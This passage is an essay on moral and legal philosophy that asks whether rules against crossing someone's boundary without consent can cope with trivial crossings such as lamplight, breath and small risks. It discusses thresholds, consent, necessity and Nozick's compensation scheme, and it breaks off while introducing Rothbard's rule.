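# Trivial physical crossings and thresholds in rules against crossing boundaries

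## What crosses a boundary all the time, and why does that trouble rules against crossing?

Several theories in moral philosophy and law, and a few proposals in AI safety, forbid crossing someone's boundary without consent. The boundary may be the skin, the edge of a plot of land, or the line between a mind and its surroundings. Supporters claim that people can apply such rules without judging how much harm a crossing does. But light, sound, heat, air and radio waves cross every body and property line all the time, and almost anything a person does sends a little more of them across. The economist David Friedman called this "trespass by single photons and single molecules of carbon dioxide", a phrase that the Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* quotes. If these crossings count, the rule forbids even lighting a match. Exempting them requires a threshold, and choosing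 one may bring back the judgments of harm that supporters wanted to avoid.

Friedman (1989), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, raised this problem for the many fellow libertarians who believed that their whole political position followed from one simple principle, such as that everyone has an absolute right to control his own property so long as he respects the same right in others. He asks what counts as violating that right. Someone who fires a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door surely violates the neighbour's rights, as much as if he had used a machine gun. But if the right is absolute, turning the beam down to the brightness of a flashlight should make no difference, since nobody may use the neighbour's land without permission and the neighbour decides which invasions to put up with.

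On this principle, shining a lamp in a window or striking a match is also an invasion. Anyone who can see the light from his own land, if only through a powerful telescope, has proof that some of the photons have arrived there, and he could demand that the light go out. People also exhale carbon dioxide, which is a pollutant, so a person with no right to put a single molecule of pollution on anyone else's land would need all the neighbours' permission to breathe. Friedman argued that the simple principle, taken literally, implies these conclusions, though he did not suppose that any libertarian accepted them. He also argued that owning land on those terms is worth very little, because every owner within sight can veto what every other owner does.

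### What crosses

The quantities are large. A household lamp that emits about 3 watts of visible light sends out roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ photons a second, since one photon of green light carries about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 100 metres, with nothing in the way, the photons have spread over a sphere of about 126,000 square metres. A dark-adapted pupil is about 7 millimetres across, so about 2.5 billion of them enter it every second. At 10 kilometres the number would still be some 250,000 a second if the air absorbed nothing.

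By the same arithmetic, a front door of 2 square metres, 100 metres from the lamp, receives about 50 millionths of a watt. Friedman's laser delivers a billion watts to it, about twenty trillion times as much. It's hard to find any other difference that a rule about photons on doors could use. In *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?*, Huemer (2017) makes the general point that the lamp and the laser differ physically only in the number and energy of the photons, so there must be some amount of light at which shining it first violates the neighbour's rights.

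Other things cross boundaries just as freely. An exhaled breath contains several hundred billion billion molecules of carbon dioxide, along with water vapour and often germs. Freiman, in *Trivial Rights Infringements*, uses the example of a car pulling out of a driveway and emitting particles, a few of which settle in the neighbour's lungs. A resting human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, some of which warms whoever sits nearby. Speech moves the air on the far side of a fence, even at distances where no one could hear it.

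Radio waves have already led to a lawsuit. Arthur Firstenberg sued his neighbour Raphaela Monribot for $1.43 million because her iPhone, Wi-Fi connection, dimmer switches and fluorescent bulbs sent photons towards him. The Big Questions' *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015) reports that the case had by then lasted five years, and quotes the journalist George Johnson's view that in a saner world it "would have been dead on arrival in court". Firstenberg said that the photons were damaging his health, which has essentially no scientific basis. Under an absolute rule against crossing, he would not have needed to claim harm, only to show that the photons arrived, which nobody could seriously dispute.

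Other acts probably won't cross a boundary, but the crossing would be terrible if it happened. Friedman imagines a man who loads one cartridge into a revolver, spins the cylinder and points it at someone else's head. Most people would agree that the victim may knock the gun away before the man pulls the trigger. Friedman then imagines the revolver with a thousand chambers, or a million. Similarly, a private plane with a cruising radius of a thousand miles has some tiny chance of going off course and crashing through any given roof in that circle. Under an absolute rule against crossing boundaries, the pilot would have to ask permission from everyone in the circle before taking off.

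Here, a *crossing* is any passage of matter, energy or influence over a boundary, whether or not it is wrong. The *holder* is the person whose body or property the boundary encloses. A crossing is an *intrusion* if the rule counts it against the person who caused it. Everyone agrees that lamps and breathing cause crossings, but people disagree about which of those crossings are intrusions.

### Why anyone wanted such a rule

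A *boundary-based rule* forbids acts because they cross a person's boundary without consent, whatever harm they do, whereas a *harm-based rule* forbids acts because of how badly they set back someone's interests. The common-law rule against trespass, or entering another's land without permission, is a familiar boundary-based rule, since the owner could traditionally sue without proving any damage. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) extends this idea to all of tort and criminal law, which he treats as prohibitions against invading others.

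Harm-based and boundary-based rules often forbid the same acts. They differ when a crossing does the holder no harm, or does others so much good that the harm looks small beside it. A surgeon who could save several patients with one healthy person's organs has a case for taking them under a simple harm-based rule that adds up gains and losses, but not under a boundary-based rule. The philosopher David Sobel, who criticises boundary-based rules, explains their appeal in these terms. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel, 2012) examines *self-ownership*, the view that each person has property-like rights over his or her own body and mind. Its supporters could say that the state may not take a citizen's blood for someone who needs it more, or stop adults from smoking what they like, because a person's body belongs to that person. They didn't have to show that taking the blood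 would do the donor much harm. Sobel thinks this was the whole attraction, because the older defences of personal liberty, which rested on its good consequences, became insecure when someone had to add up the harms and benefits of each interference.

Murray Rothbard, an economist who did much to shape modern American libertarianism, held to this even where it was expensive. *Libertarianism and Pollution* recounts how he dismissed the argument that factories may pollute when their output is worth more than the damage, comparing it to the argument that freeing the slaves would raise the cost of growing cotton.

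A boundary-based rule should also be easier to check. Two people may disagree about religion, whether solitude is worth more than company, and how bad it is to lose a night's sleep, and still agree on which side of a fence a man is standing. A court or a stranger could apply the rule without first settling what makes a life go well. The AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch makes a related claim when he calls boundaries objective. Ease of checking is probably the more important of the two advantages where people with very different values have to live under one rule, and small crossings put it most at risk.

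Robert Nozick, the best-known philosopher to build a political theory on rights of this sort, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974, p. 75) that in the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny or a pin from someone violates his rights. For harms that are certain to occur, the tradition "does not select a threshold measure of harm as a lower limit", in words that Sobel quotes. The remark comes from Nozick's discussion of risk, where he considers a single cutoff for all acts, under which an act would violate someone's rights if its expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reached a fixed value.

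If stealing a pin worth one cent violates rights, then that cutoff can't be higher than one cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then has an expected harm of one cent, so it violates that person's rights just as the theft does. Many ordinary activities impose risks of about that size on somebody. So if a tradition's rules forbid stealing the pin, this cutoff can't exempt the plane.

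### The argument

The difficulty for boundary-based rules can be put in seven steps.

1. A boundary-based rule forbids every intrusion, however little harm it does.
2. Almost every human act sends some matter or energy over the boundary of someone who has not consented.
3. If every crossing is an intrusion, the rule forbids almost every act.
4. If only some crossings are intrusions, the rule needs a *threshold*, a point at which a crossing becomes an intrusion.
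5. A threshold needs a *measure*, the quantity in which people compare crossings, and a *level*, the value above which a crossing is an intrusion. Often it also needs a *reference person*, the real or imagined holder whose sensitivity fixes the level.
6. Someone has to choose each of these, and the choice may depend on a ranking of people's interests that the rule does not state. Call such a ranking a *hidden harm judgment*.
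7. To the extent that it does, the rule is a harm-based rule after all, and loses the advantages that made people want a boundary-based one.

Few people deny the second step once they have seen the numbers. The third depends on trivial intrusions being hard to outweigh, which Sobel argues using an invented pollutant. Cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories all emit it, and its only effect is to make people itch once a year. The itch is stronger the more of the pollutant has landed on their skin, but it is never worse than annoying. Still, the pollutant irritates the skin of people who didn't agree to it. If the size of the harm has no bearing on how strict the prohibition is, then justifying one itch should take as much social good as justifying the taking of one spare kidney. The pollutant causes a great many itches, and the benefits of toasters could not justify taking that many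 kidneys. The rule would shut down much of the world's economy, and perhaps most uses of fire.

If liberty just means doing what violates nobody's rights, then a ban on driving takes away no liberty, because there was never a right to drive. Yet Nozick wrote that a society which banned all such acts "would ill fit a picture of a free society". Sobel infers that libertarians have been working with two pictures of liberty, one in which a person is free so long as no one violates his rights and one in which he has plenty of worthwhile things he may do. They had assumed that the two would go together, but a ban on trivial crossings would protect everyone's rights while leaving people few worthwhile things they may do.

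A defender of boundaries can reply to the third step by adopting the ordinary idea of property, which has never treated a neighbour's porch light as an intrusion. Sobel objects that ordinary ideas of property also allow the state to tax people and give the money to others, which most of the libertarians he is discussing call a violation of property rights. If they let custom settle whether the porch light is an intrusion, they need a reason why it doesn't also settle whether the tax is one. This objection seems right against those libertarians, but it has less force against someone who wants a boundary-based rule for bodies and homes and doesn't object to taxes.

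The problem extends beyond libertarians. Freiman points out that John Rawls, whose theory of justice supports a good deal of redistribution, also gave people a right of bodily integrity that could be infringed only for the sake of other basic liberties. If every crossing infringes that right, so does a particle of exhaust in a neighbour's lungs. Freiman says the best explanation of why people may emit the particle is that it does trivial harm, if any, while driving does a lot of good. He concludes that we should move away from strict rights and towards something like utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. His argument depends on there being no better explanation.

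If a rule forbids only *significant* crossings, Friedman asks, who decides which crossings are significant? If the holder decides, a holder who objects to photons can still forbid every lamp in sight. If someone else decides by looking at the damage, then "we are back to judging legal rules by their consequences", as Friedman puts it. He also notes that once a libertarian says a violation must *really injure* the holder, a supporter of taxation can say that taxes don't really injure anyone, because the services they pay for are worth more than the taxes.

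Even careful statements of boundary-based rules already include a qualification about harm. Sobel quotes Rothbard in 1970 proposing "simply to enjoin anyone from injecting pollutants into the air", with no mention of damage. But in the later book that *Libertarianism and Pollution* discusses, Rothbard describes as aggression those emanations "which injure person or property". He would need a theory of injury to say how much the word *injure* restricts the rule. Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, defines infringing a right as crossing its boundaries without suitable authorization. His examples of suitable authorization are the holder's permission and the fact that the crossing does not set back the holder's interests. Because of the second example, one must look at the holder's interests to tell whether a right has been infringed, even though the definition mentions only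 boundaries and authorization.

### Measure, level and reference person

Friedman's question about significance runs several choices together, and they can go wrong separately.

The choice of measure, which looks like the most technical of them, changes which source counts as the bigger intruder. One might count photons, since photons are what cross. A Wi-Fi router that transmits a tenth of a watt at 2.4 gigahertz emits about 6 × 10²² photons a second, some 7,500 times as many as the 3-watt lamp, because each radio photon carries so little energy. But the lamp emits thirty times as much power, and the neighbour can't see anything the router emits. Physics provides all three quantities but doesn't determine which of them a rule about intrusions should use. Someone who picks brightness to the eye has probably done so because he cares about glare and sleep, which is a respectable reason but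 also a judgment about harm.

Even after we agree on what to measure, a rule against crossing boundaries still needs a threshold. Huemer gives the example of aircraft. A homeowner can demand that an airline not fly its jets 500 feet above the roof, but can't demand that it keep them from passing at 20,000 feet. No one disputes how to measure height, but the homeowner's right ends somewhere between those two figures, and Huemer finds it implausible that moral principles alone determine where.

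The choice of reference person matters because holders differ. The Mises Institute's article describes a man who dreads other people's photons. He either demands an enormous sum whenever lamplight reaches him or refuses any payment and forbids the lamp. Firstenberg's case was fairly similar. If the threshold depends on each holder's own reactions, the most sensitive person in the neighbourhood sets it for everybody. If it depends on a typical holder's reactions, someone has decided that the unusual holder's distress doesn't count, or counts for less than his neighbours' use of light. Friedman's telescope raises the same question on a smaller scale, since light far too faint for the naked eye may ruin an astronomer's observations.

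None of this proves that every threshold contains a hidden harm judgment. The sixth step of the argument says only that the choice *may* depend on one, and the claim has to be checked proposal by proposal. A simple test will do for that purpose: **could two people who disagree about which harms matter still agree on this measure and this level?**

Suppose one of them thinks a neighbour's light is bad only because it keeps people awake, while the other sleeps well anywhere but cares a great deal about seeing the stars. They can agree on whether the neighbour has walked onto the lawn, but they will disagree about a limit on the light that falls on a bedroom window. The first will accept the measure and argue only about the number. The second will reject the measure itself, because a lamp shielded from the window may still light up the sky. The window limit therefore fails the test. It may still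 be an excellent limit, but whoever defends it has to defend a view about which harms matter, and can't present the limit as following from the boundary.

The agreement has to come from the rule and the facts, not from luck. Two people whose rankings differ might happen to settle on the same number for different reasons, or split the difference because they are tired of arguing. Their agreement would show that they can live together, which has some value, but each would still have relied on their own view of harm to reach it.

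The *zero threshold* passes the test easily. Under it, every crossing without consent is an intrusion, however small, so the level is zero on any measure and no reference person is needed. The sleeper and the stargazer can both apply it without comparing their interests. But it forbids nearly everything, which was the problem in the third step. Its defenders therefore have to permit some crossings on other grounds, as Nozick did when he allowed some on condition of payment.

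## Can every crossing count if consent, necessity or payment can excuse it?

A defender of boundaries can hold that every crossing counts, however small, and that ordinary life goes on because nearly all small crossings can be excused. Perhaps neighbours tacitly consent to the light from each other's lamps, perhaps nobody can live without sending something over the fence, or perhaps the lamp's owner can pay for the light that crosses. If any of these excuses worked, nobody would need to set a limit on how bright a lamp may be.

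### The fullest right

The zero threshold came from an attempt to make self-ownership precise, not to embarrass libertarians. Critics had complained that self-ownership was too vague to settle anything. G. A. Cohen, whom Sobel describes as Nozick's sharpest critic, answered that it should mean "the fullest right a person (logically) can have over herself", provided that everyone else has the same right. A self-owner then has every protection that all people can have at once, so nobody needs to argue about which protections she has.

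Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka are left-libertarians, who combine self-ownership with the view that land and other natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* defines full ownership of a thing as roughly the logically strongest set of rights over it that one person can have while other people have the same rights over everything else. One set of rights is logically stronger than another if it contains all the rights in the other set and some more. Full ownership includes the right to control the use of the thing, and the paper counts every physical effect that a person can have on it as a use, even one that nobody foresaw. Someone who switches on a lamp therefore uses every wall that the light reaches.

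Vallentyne and colleagues argue that even rights this strong do not conflict. Suppose Ann has a full right to use her hammer and Ben has a full right to keep his car in one piece. Owning the hammer gives Ann permission to use it, but hammering on the car also uses the car, and for that she needs Ben's permission. Their rights are consistent because a person's freedom to use her own things always gives way to other people's right to keep her effects off theirs. Sobel notes that the definition yields definite answers partly because of this priority. Once the right to exclude has priority, the threshold has to be zero, since any higher threshold would take away a protection that everyone could have had.

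Vallentyne and colleagues describe a severe consequence of full self-ownership. Someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a small bit of stone flying a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks another person's hand. Under full self-ownership, the firefighter has violated that person's rights, even though the chip was very unlikely to hit anyone, the firefighter couldn't reasonably have foreseen that it would, the harm was trivial, and putting out the fire may have prevented a catastrophe. Vallentyne and colleagues expect most people with strong libertarian leanings to reject this, and they settle for a looser kind of self-ownership that may make an exception where one or more of those four things is true. They therefore give the most exact statement of the zero threshold and abandon it in the same article, although Sobel observes that Steiner and Vallentyne don't clearly reject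 it when they write alone.

### Do the critics have the wrong idea of self-ownership?

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, had already argued that rights of this kind forbid a great deal of ordinary life. People associated John Locke's natural property rights with governments that leave business alone, but Railton argued that applying these rights to pollution requires serious restrictions on what Locke's followers had always regarded as a person's own affair. In his example, which Badhwar quotes in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, a gardener sprays his lettuce with insecticide. The spray drifts next door, where the neighbour breathes it and develops a nervous disorder. The gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary even if he neither intended nor could have foreseen this, because his obligation concerns where the insecticide goes, not what he knew.

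Sobel points out in a companion essay, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, that the same reasoning applies to any fire, so it doesn't depend on a harm as serious as a nervous disorder. Railton also raised the opposite objection, that these rights may restrict too little when someone imposes a risk that never turns into damage. A bullet that stays in the chamber crosses no boundary, so a rule against only completed crossings could forbid a candle but not what Friedman's man does with the revolver.

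Badhwar, a philosopher sympathetic to self-ownership, replies that the critics have the wrong conception of the right. Consequentialists such as Railton judge acts by their results, so they naturally think that someone can have a duty not to do something he doesn't know he is doing. She argues that, on a theory of rights, an act violates a right only if the person intended the crossing or could have foreseen and avoided it. For example, a man hasn't committed a home invasion if the wind blows him into someone's house.

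Sobel had anticipated something like this. Suppose the neighbour can see the insecticide coming and the gardener can't. She may surely defend herself, and Sobel takes this as a sign that her rights are under threat. Badhwar answers that people may also defend themselves against wild animals and tornadoes, which violate nobody's rights. That is right, but a tornado has no rights, and the gardener does. If the neighbour may knock the sprayer out of his hands, we need to explain why he has no complaint against her, and the obvious explanation is that his insecticide was about to cross her boundary.

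That dispute has little bearing on the lamp, because anyone who switches on a porch light knows that some of it will reach the house opposite. Badhwar needs another argument for foreseeable crossings, and hers is that the right to exclude others exists to protect people's freedom to live as they please. If nobody can act at all without violating somebody's right to exclude, the limits of that right are in the wrong place. She also claims that such rights would be incompatible with each other. That seems mistaken, given what Vallentyne and colleagues say about the hammer. Every member of a committee can hold a veto without contradiction, even if the committee then never does anything. But her point about the purpose of the right still stands.

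Brennan and van der Vossen (2017) make a similar reply in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*. In their example, one of them drives past the other's parked car, and his tyres fling a small rock against its tyres. No system of property treats this as a violation, and nobody objects when a passer-by sheds skin cells on the car or very slightly distorts its shape with his gravity. Nobody concludes from these cases that car ownership is a confused idea, and Brennan and van der Vossen see no reason to conclude this about owning one's body.

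On their account, self-ownership combines protection against unwanted incursions with freedom to use one's own person, and more of one means less of the other. Full self-ownership is simply the mix with all of the protection and none of the freedom, and the choice among mixes depends on which is morally most desirable.

They may well be right about what ordinary people mean by owning something, but both replies reject the zero threshold without replacing it. Badhwar concludes that everyone's rights must leave room for "minor, unintended, and unavoidable intrusions", but applying the word *minor* requires a way to measure intrusions and a level at which they stop being minor. In a question for students at the end of their chapter, Brennan and van der Vossen contrast a flashlight shone on a house for two seconds with a floodlight on a bedroom window for an hour at midnight. They leave students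 to decide where in between the light becomes a violation, and why. A sleeper and a stargazer would want different mixes of protection and freedom, so it's hard to see how anyone could answer without judging which interests matter more.

Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, instead counts every crossing that a person causes, but not those with natural causes such as the sun or a volcano. Even a trivial crossing is therefore an infringement if it lacks consent, and it is wrong unless something justifies it.

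### Silent and mutual consent

Someone who lights a lamp cannot first ask everyone nearby for consent. The area within 10 kilometres of the lamp is about 314 square kilometres, which would hold about 31,000 people in a country with 100 people per square kilometre. Their consent can excuse the lamp only if it is tacit.

Torpman quotes Friedman's description of how this might work, in which a person who breathes and turns on lights implicitly permits others to do the same to him. Nozick dismissed tacit consent, writing that it "isn't worth the paper it is not written on". Libertarians have a particular reason to agree with him, since a government can claim that people consent to its taxes by continuing to live under it. If switching on a light counts as agreeing to everyone else's lights, it's not obvious why using the roads doesn't count as agreeing to pay for them.

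Torpman accepts that a person can consent silently, provided she acts freely and knows what she is doing. He argues that everybody emits some greenhouse gases by breathing, eating and digesting, and so consents to others emitting that much. But a person who will die if she stops breathing doesn't breathe freely in the sense his condition requires, so it's odd to treat her breathing as permission. Torpman seems to recognize this difficulty, because for people too poor to emit even a subsistence amount he drops consent and argues from necessity.

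He also holds that a person consents only to the amount that she emits herself, so poor people who emit little have not agreed to rich people's flights. He rejects the reply that they would have agreed if they had been richer, because only actual consent counts. He also rejects the idea that people consent in proportion to their means, because a poor man who consumes everything available to him would then have agreed to any amount of consumption by anyone.

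This version of consent sets a level after all, at whatever the most abstemious person emits. Torpman accepts the results. If one person cancels out her emissions completely by paying for tree planting and the like, then everyone else who can do so must do so too. If everybody emitted more than they needed, on the other hand, these emissions would have everybody's consent. The first person to build a factory could not appeal to other people's factories as a sign of their consent. Torpman replies that people who took jobs in the early factories arguably did consent, but that many others breathed lead, sulphur and mercury without agreeing to it, and that the industrialists wronged them. (Rothbard would have been easier on a factory that got there first, since he allowed polluters to acquire a right to continue by prior use.)

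Torpman's conclusion is reasonable for mercury but much less so for lamps. If a single neighbour preferred to sit in the dark, nobody else would be permitted to turn on a light they didn't need.

Torpman also has the advantage of considering only one kind of pollution, so he can compare people by how many tons they emit. Neighbours cross each other's boundaries in different ways. One has a floodlight, another has a barking dog, and a third burns leaves. Finding out whether the dog's owner has consented to the floodlight means working out how much barking is equivalent to how much glare, and that requires deciding how much each bothers people.

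Risks raise the same problem. Nozick mentions a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people might each agree to let others impose trivial risks on them in return for permission to do the same. As Sobel reports, Railton replied that the risks people impose on each other are far too unequal for such an exchange.

Suppose a man flies a private plane every weekend, and a woman who lives under his flight path travels by bicycle. If an agreement about risk lets each person impose any risk below some limit, he can keep flying, but she has no reason to sign because she gets a permission she has no use for. If it lets people impose only as much risk as they receive, he has to give up flying. An agreement between people who all drive about the same amount would be fairer, but the people most in need of a rule are those whose habits differ. And because the agreement covers only *trivial*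 risks, whoever drafts it must first choose a threshold.

### What people can't help doing

Necessity is a more natural excuse for breathing than consent. Torpman bases this excuse on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He borrows the philosopher Henry Shue's idea of subsistence emissions, which people must produce to meet their basic needs. He suggests adding these up over a year or a lifetime, and on the lifetime count someone could make up for extravagant years with frugal ones. Emissions beyond that amount need a different justification, and he concludes that most of them have none.

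Even exhaling, the clearest case, is unavoidable only in the sense that people would die if they stopped. Calling an act "unavoidable" means that avoiding it would require a greater sacrifice than anyone should have to make, and someone has to judge how great that is. The political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen, whose argument the Mises Institute's article on photons quotes at length, says this openly. Staying alive requires breathing, eating, drinking and keeping warm, all of which produce pollutants. People also spread germs when they breathe and talk, which may do others some harm. They foresee this, but Mulkeen holds that they are "innocent of wrongdoing because we have no reasonable alternative". They therefore owe the people they affect no compensation, or much less than they otherwise would.

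Mulkeen extends the excuse beyond survival to cover the wide freedom of movement that people need for a normal life. She has to, because a rule that permitted breathing and cooking but not going outdoors would be little better than the zero threshold. In his article, David Gordon calls the proposal valuable but points out that it depends heavily on what counts as normal. Social convention largely determines that, and many libertarians don't want convention to decide what their rights are. Gordon then fairly asks whether they have a reasonable alternative.

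A written list of basic needs or liberties wouldn't settle which crossings are excused, because someone would still have to decide what goes on it. Suppose one neighbour thinks a piano is a luxury and another thinks a life without music is hardly a normal one. They can agree that the sound of the piano crosses the fence and how loud it is, but they won't agree about whether the pianist has an excuse. Their disagreement is about the interests of the person who makes the noise, whereas most thresholds raise questions about the person who hears it, but it too depends on a ranking of interests that the boundary doesn't supply.

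Whether necessity excuses a crossing depends on why someone sent light or smoke over the fence, not on how much arrived. It would excuse a stove that someone needs for heat even if the smoke made the neighbours cough, but not a string of decorative lights that sent them only a few photons. A defender could reply that a very smoky stove often has a reasonable alternative, but that would not excuse the lights. Most trivial crossings in a modern town are like the lights, since people don't need to light their shop windows, wear perfume or play the radio in the garden. Anyone who calls these things necessary for a normal life is probably excusing them because they do very little harm.

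### Crossing and paying

Nozick's solution takes size into account without setting a threshold. Everyone agrees that people who damage a neighbour's property should pay for it afterwards. As Sobel reads him, Nozick goes further and allows a person to plan in advance to cross someone's boundary without consent, provided that she pays adequate compensation. Lawyers call this kind of protection a liability rule, as opposed to a property rule, which would let the owner refuse. Sobel admits that Nozick's discussion is disorganised and that few readers have attributed this view to him, but argues that it is the best reading.

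The standard of adequate compensation comes from economics. An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations of goods that a person ranks equally. Full compensation keeps the rights holder on as high a curve as he would have occupied if nobody had crossed his boundary. Suppose Carla wants to floodlight her tennis court, and some of the light will reach Dev's garden. Dev would be exactly as content with a lit garden and an extra $40 a year as with a dark garden and no payment. Carla may then turn on the lights without his agreement if she pays him $40 a year, but she infringes his rights if she pays only $30.

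The judgment has to be Dev's own, which protects him from people who think a brighter garden would be good for him. The same standard explains why someone may push a stranger out of the path of a bus. Unless the stranger wanted to die, he will prefer being pushed to being hit, so the rescuer owes him nothing.

Small crossings require little compensation under this scheme. If a cent a year would make up for how much a porch light bothers Dev, then the price is a cent a year. Polluters could pay into a common fund that compensates everyone for the tiny risks imposed on them, without asking millions of people for permission. A polluter would pay more for a more dangerous pollutant, and would have to stop if she couldn't afford it. In Nozick's example of airport noise, the airline should use the noisier planes only if the passengers gain more than the neighbours lose, and those who benefit must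 actually pay the neighbours, not just be able to.

Sobel ultimately rejects the scheme but readily grants that it has attractions. It allows changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off by their own standards, many of which strict property rights would forbid. It also sacrifices no one, because it never permits a crossing that leaves the holder worse off.

Torpman objects that paying for a crossing can't make it permissible, because compensation repairs a wrong already done, the violation of someone's right to control what is theirs. Carla could offer Dev money in advance to get his consent, but then his consent, not the payment, would excuse the crossing. The objection holds if the right to control is absolute, but under Nozick's scheme it isn't. The objection therefore mainly shows how far the scheme departs from the zero threshold, rather than that the scheme is wrong.

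Torpman is a little more open to compensation in kind, such as a traveller planting trees to make up for her emissions. A return flight between New York and London puts more than a ton of greenhouse gases into the air straight away, and trees take much longer to remove that much. The people the emissions reach in the meantime are not necessarily the people who benefit later. Still, he thinks the trees may take away people's reasons for objecting to the flight.

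### Nozick's three limits

Nozick did not want people to be free to break each other's arms for a fee. He gave three main reasons for restricting his scheme, but Sobel argues that none of them justifies a restriction.

One reason is that the scheme divides the gains unfairly. If lighting the court is worth $100 to Carla and she pays Dev his lowest price of $40, she keeps the whole gain of $60. Sobel compares this to forcing anyone who sells milk to announce truthfully the lowest price he would take. He thinks the complaint is reasonable but easy to remedy, since Carla could pay more. If she paid $70, they would each gain $30, but Dev's boundary would be no more sacred than before.

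Nozick's longest argument is about fear. If anyone may break another person's arm and pay for it, people whose arms haven't been broken will still be afraid, and it's unclear who should compensate them. Sobel answers that fear alone doesn't amount to a crossing. Libertarians deny that anyone has an enforceable duty to rescue a man who falls down a well. Many people might rationally fear dying that way, but libertarians don't conclude that those who decline to help owe them compensation. Nozick himself wrote that an act must cross a boundary before anyone can consider forbidding it. If fear did call for compensation, breaking an arm would cost so much that the scheme would rule it out without any added limit.

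Sobel seems right that the limit is hard to defend on Nozick's principles. If Nozick kept it, though, it would work as a threshold. Almost nobody lives in fear of porch lights, so people could let their light cross a boundary and pay compensation, but they would need permission before an assault. The threshold would depend on how frightened people are, and fear is one of the harms that a boundary-based rule was supposed to let people ignore.

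Nozick's remaining worry was that the scheme uses people as means and upsets their plans, which is a cost to them. Sobel replies that if this is a cost, compensation can cover it. If Nozick meant something more than a cost, he never explained how a crossing sacrifices a person to anyone when it leaves him no less content with his situation.

At one point Nozick also makes the permission depend on how expensive it is to reach an agreement beforehand. That would excuse photon crossings, since nobody can negotiate with 31,000 people about a lamp. But Sobel points out that it makes little sense on a theory of rights, and quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's remark that "when the going gets tough, rights theorists tend to turn utilitarian". If crossing without consent infringes a right, the inconvenience of asking doesn't excuse it, and if it doesn't infringe a right, people should be free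 to cross even where asking is easy.

Without the limits, the scheme conflicts with other views Nozick held. He said that the core of owning something is the right to decide what happens to it, yet the scheme lets others decide what happens to a person's body if they compensate that person. He had complained that redistributive taxation gives people partial ownership of one another, and Sobel argues that the same complaint applies to Nozick's scheme. Nozick also thought that people deserve strong protection because they can make plans and carry them out. A scheme that lets others interrupt those plans whenever they can make up for it with other satisfactions does not protect that ability.

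The conflict is sharpest when the holder says no in advance. Dev might tell Carla that she may not light his garden however much she pays, and then find, after she does it anyway, that he is content with $40. Either his refusal has no effect, or Nozick has to restrict the scheme whenever someone refuses.

### The man who can't be bought

Sobel mainly objects that the scheme doesn't solve the problem that led Nozick to propose it. He imagines someone like Howard Hughes, who is very rich, has little interest in what industry offers and is extremely fussy about contaminants. For a slight increase in the pollution of the air he breathes, this man will accept either no sum or only an extravagant one, although the effect on his health is very small. Since nobody can compensate him, he alone is enough to restore the zero threshold, and nobody whose smoke reaches him may pollute his air. Sobel credits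 Railton with essentially the same point.

It might help to compensate people for a crossing's objective effect on their welfare, whatever they say they would accept. Hughes would then be due a cent like anyone else. But he would no longer be the judge of his own losses, and the scheme protected people from paternalism by letting each of them be that judge. In a later book Nozick warned that an objective standard "opens the door to despotic requirements, externally imposed". A fund that paid everyone the going rate would do much the same to Hughes, because it would measure his loss by the typical neighbour's.

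If each holder sets his own price, people who disagree about harm could arguably still agree on the scheme. The sleeper can charge for light on her window and the stargazer for light in the sky, and neither has to accept the other's view of what is bad about lamps. The boundary still determines which losses anyone has to pay for, so a neighbour who finds Carla's tennis court ugly gets nothing for that. But how much Carla pays for a crossing depends entirely on how much worse off the holder thinks it would leave him, so the scheme relies on judgments of harm throughout, even though no official makes them.

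The arrangement has problems besides the Hughes case. Holders can exaggerate how much they mind. Prices also depend on wealth, and Sobel notes that the scheme would permit a grave wrong against a desperately poor person more often, and for less money, than the same wrong against a rich one. A court would also have to find out what each holder would have accepted, not just whether someone crossed the boundary. A common price is much easier to administer, and a sensible government might well choose one, but that choice would rest on a view about whose distress is reasonable.

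Other people can't receive payment. Before modern transport, a fire might have slightly affected people whom its makers couldn't reach. Sobel also imagines islanders who impose trivial risks on each other across water none of them can cross. In both cases, fire is essential to a decent life and the harm is tiny, but under the scheme, those who light fires would infringe the rights of people they could never find.

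Death is also difficult to compensate. Suppose a pollutant gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, and each would accept a cent for the risk. The polluter could satisfy everyone by paying $10 million, but the pollutant would still kill one person on average. If the polluter owes compensation for the damage that actually occurs, probably no sum would make someone in the prime of life accept death. Nozick suggested that people might sell others the right to collect compensation after their death. That would give the polluter someone to pay, but it wouldn't help with Hughes, who objects while he is alive.

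Payment, then, excuses a trivial crossing for a small sum, so long as someone can and does pay. When nobody pays, Nozick's scheme has no way to treat a small crossing as less serious than a large one. Suppose a power station compensates everyone downwind except one hermit, whom it can't find and whose share would have been a cent. It has infringed his rights, just as a surgeon infringes a man's rights by taking his kidney and leaving no money. Sobel complains that the scheme forbids both acts unless they would prevent a catastrophe.

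## Can the senses, or the kind of thing that crosses, mark the line?

Consent, necessity and payment matter only if the lamp's owner has something to excuse. A defender of boundaries might instead argue that some crossings are not intrusions. Nobody can see, smell or feel a neighbour's radio signal, but anyone can see soot on the washing. A rule that counted only crossings people can sense would seem to avoid any judgement about how bad each one is. Rothbard proposed a rule like this in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*. Judges have been trying for much longer to draw a similar line between solid objects and everything else.

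### Rothbard's rule

Rothbard first argues that the law should forbid only physical invasions, because "harm" is too vague. Bob does Jim great harm if he wins the woman Jim was about to marry, and the inventor of a better razor blade does great harm to the man who sells the old kind, but neither has invaded anything. He holds that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, which depends on what other people choose to pay. An invasion can also be wrong without doing much damage, as when someone spits in another person's face.

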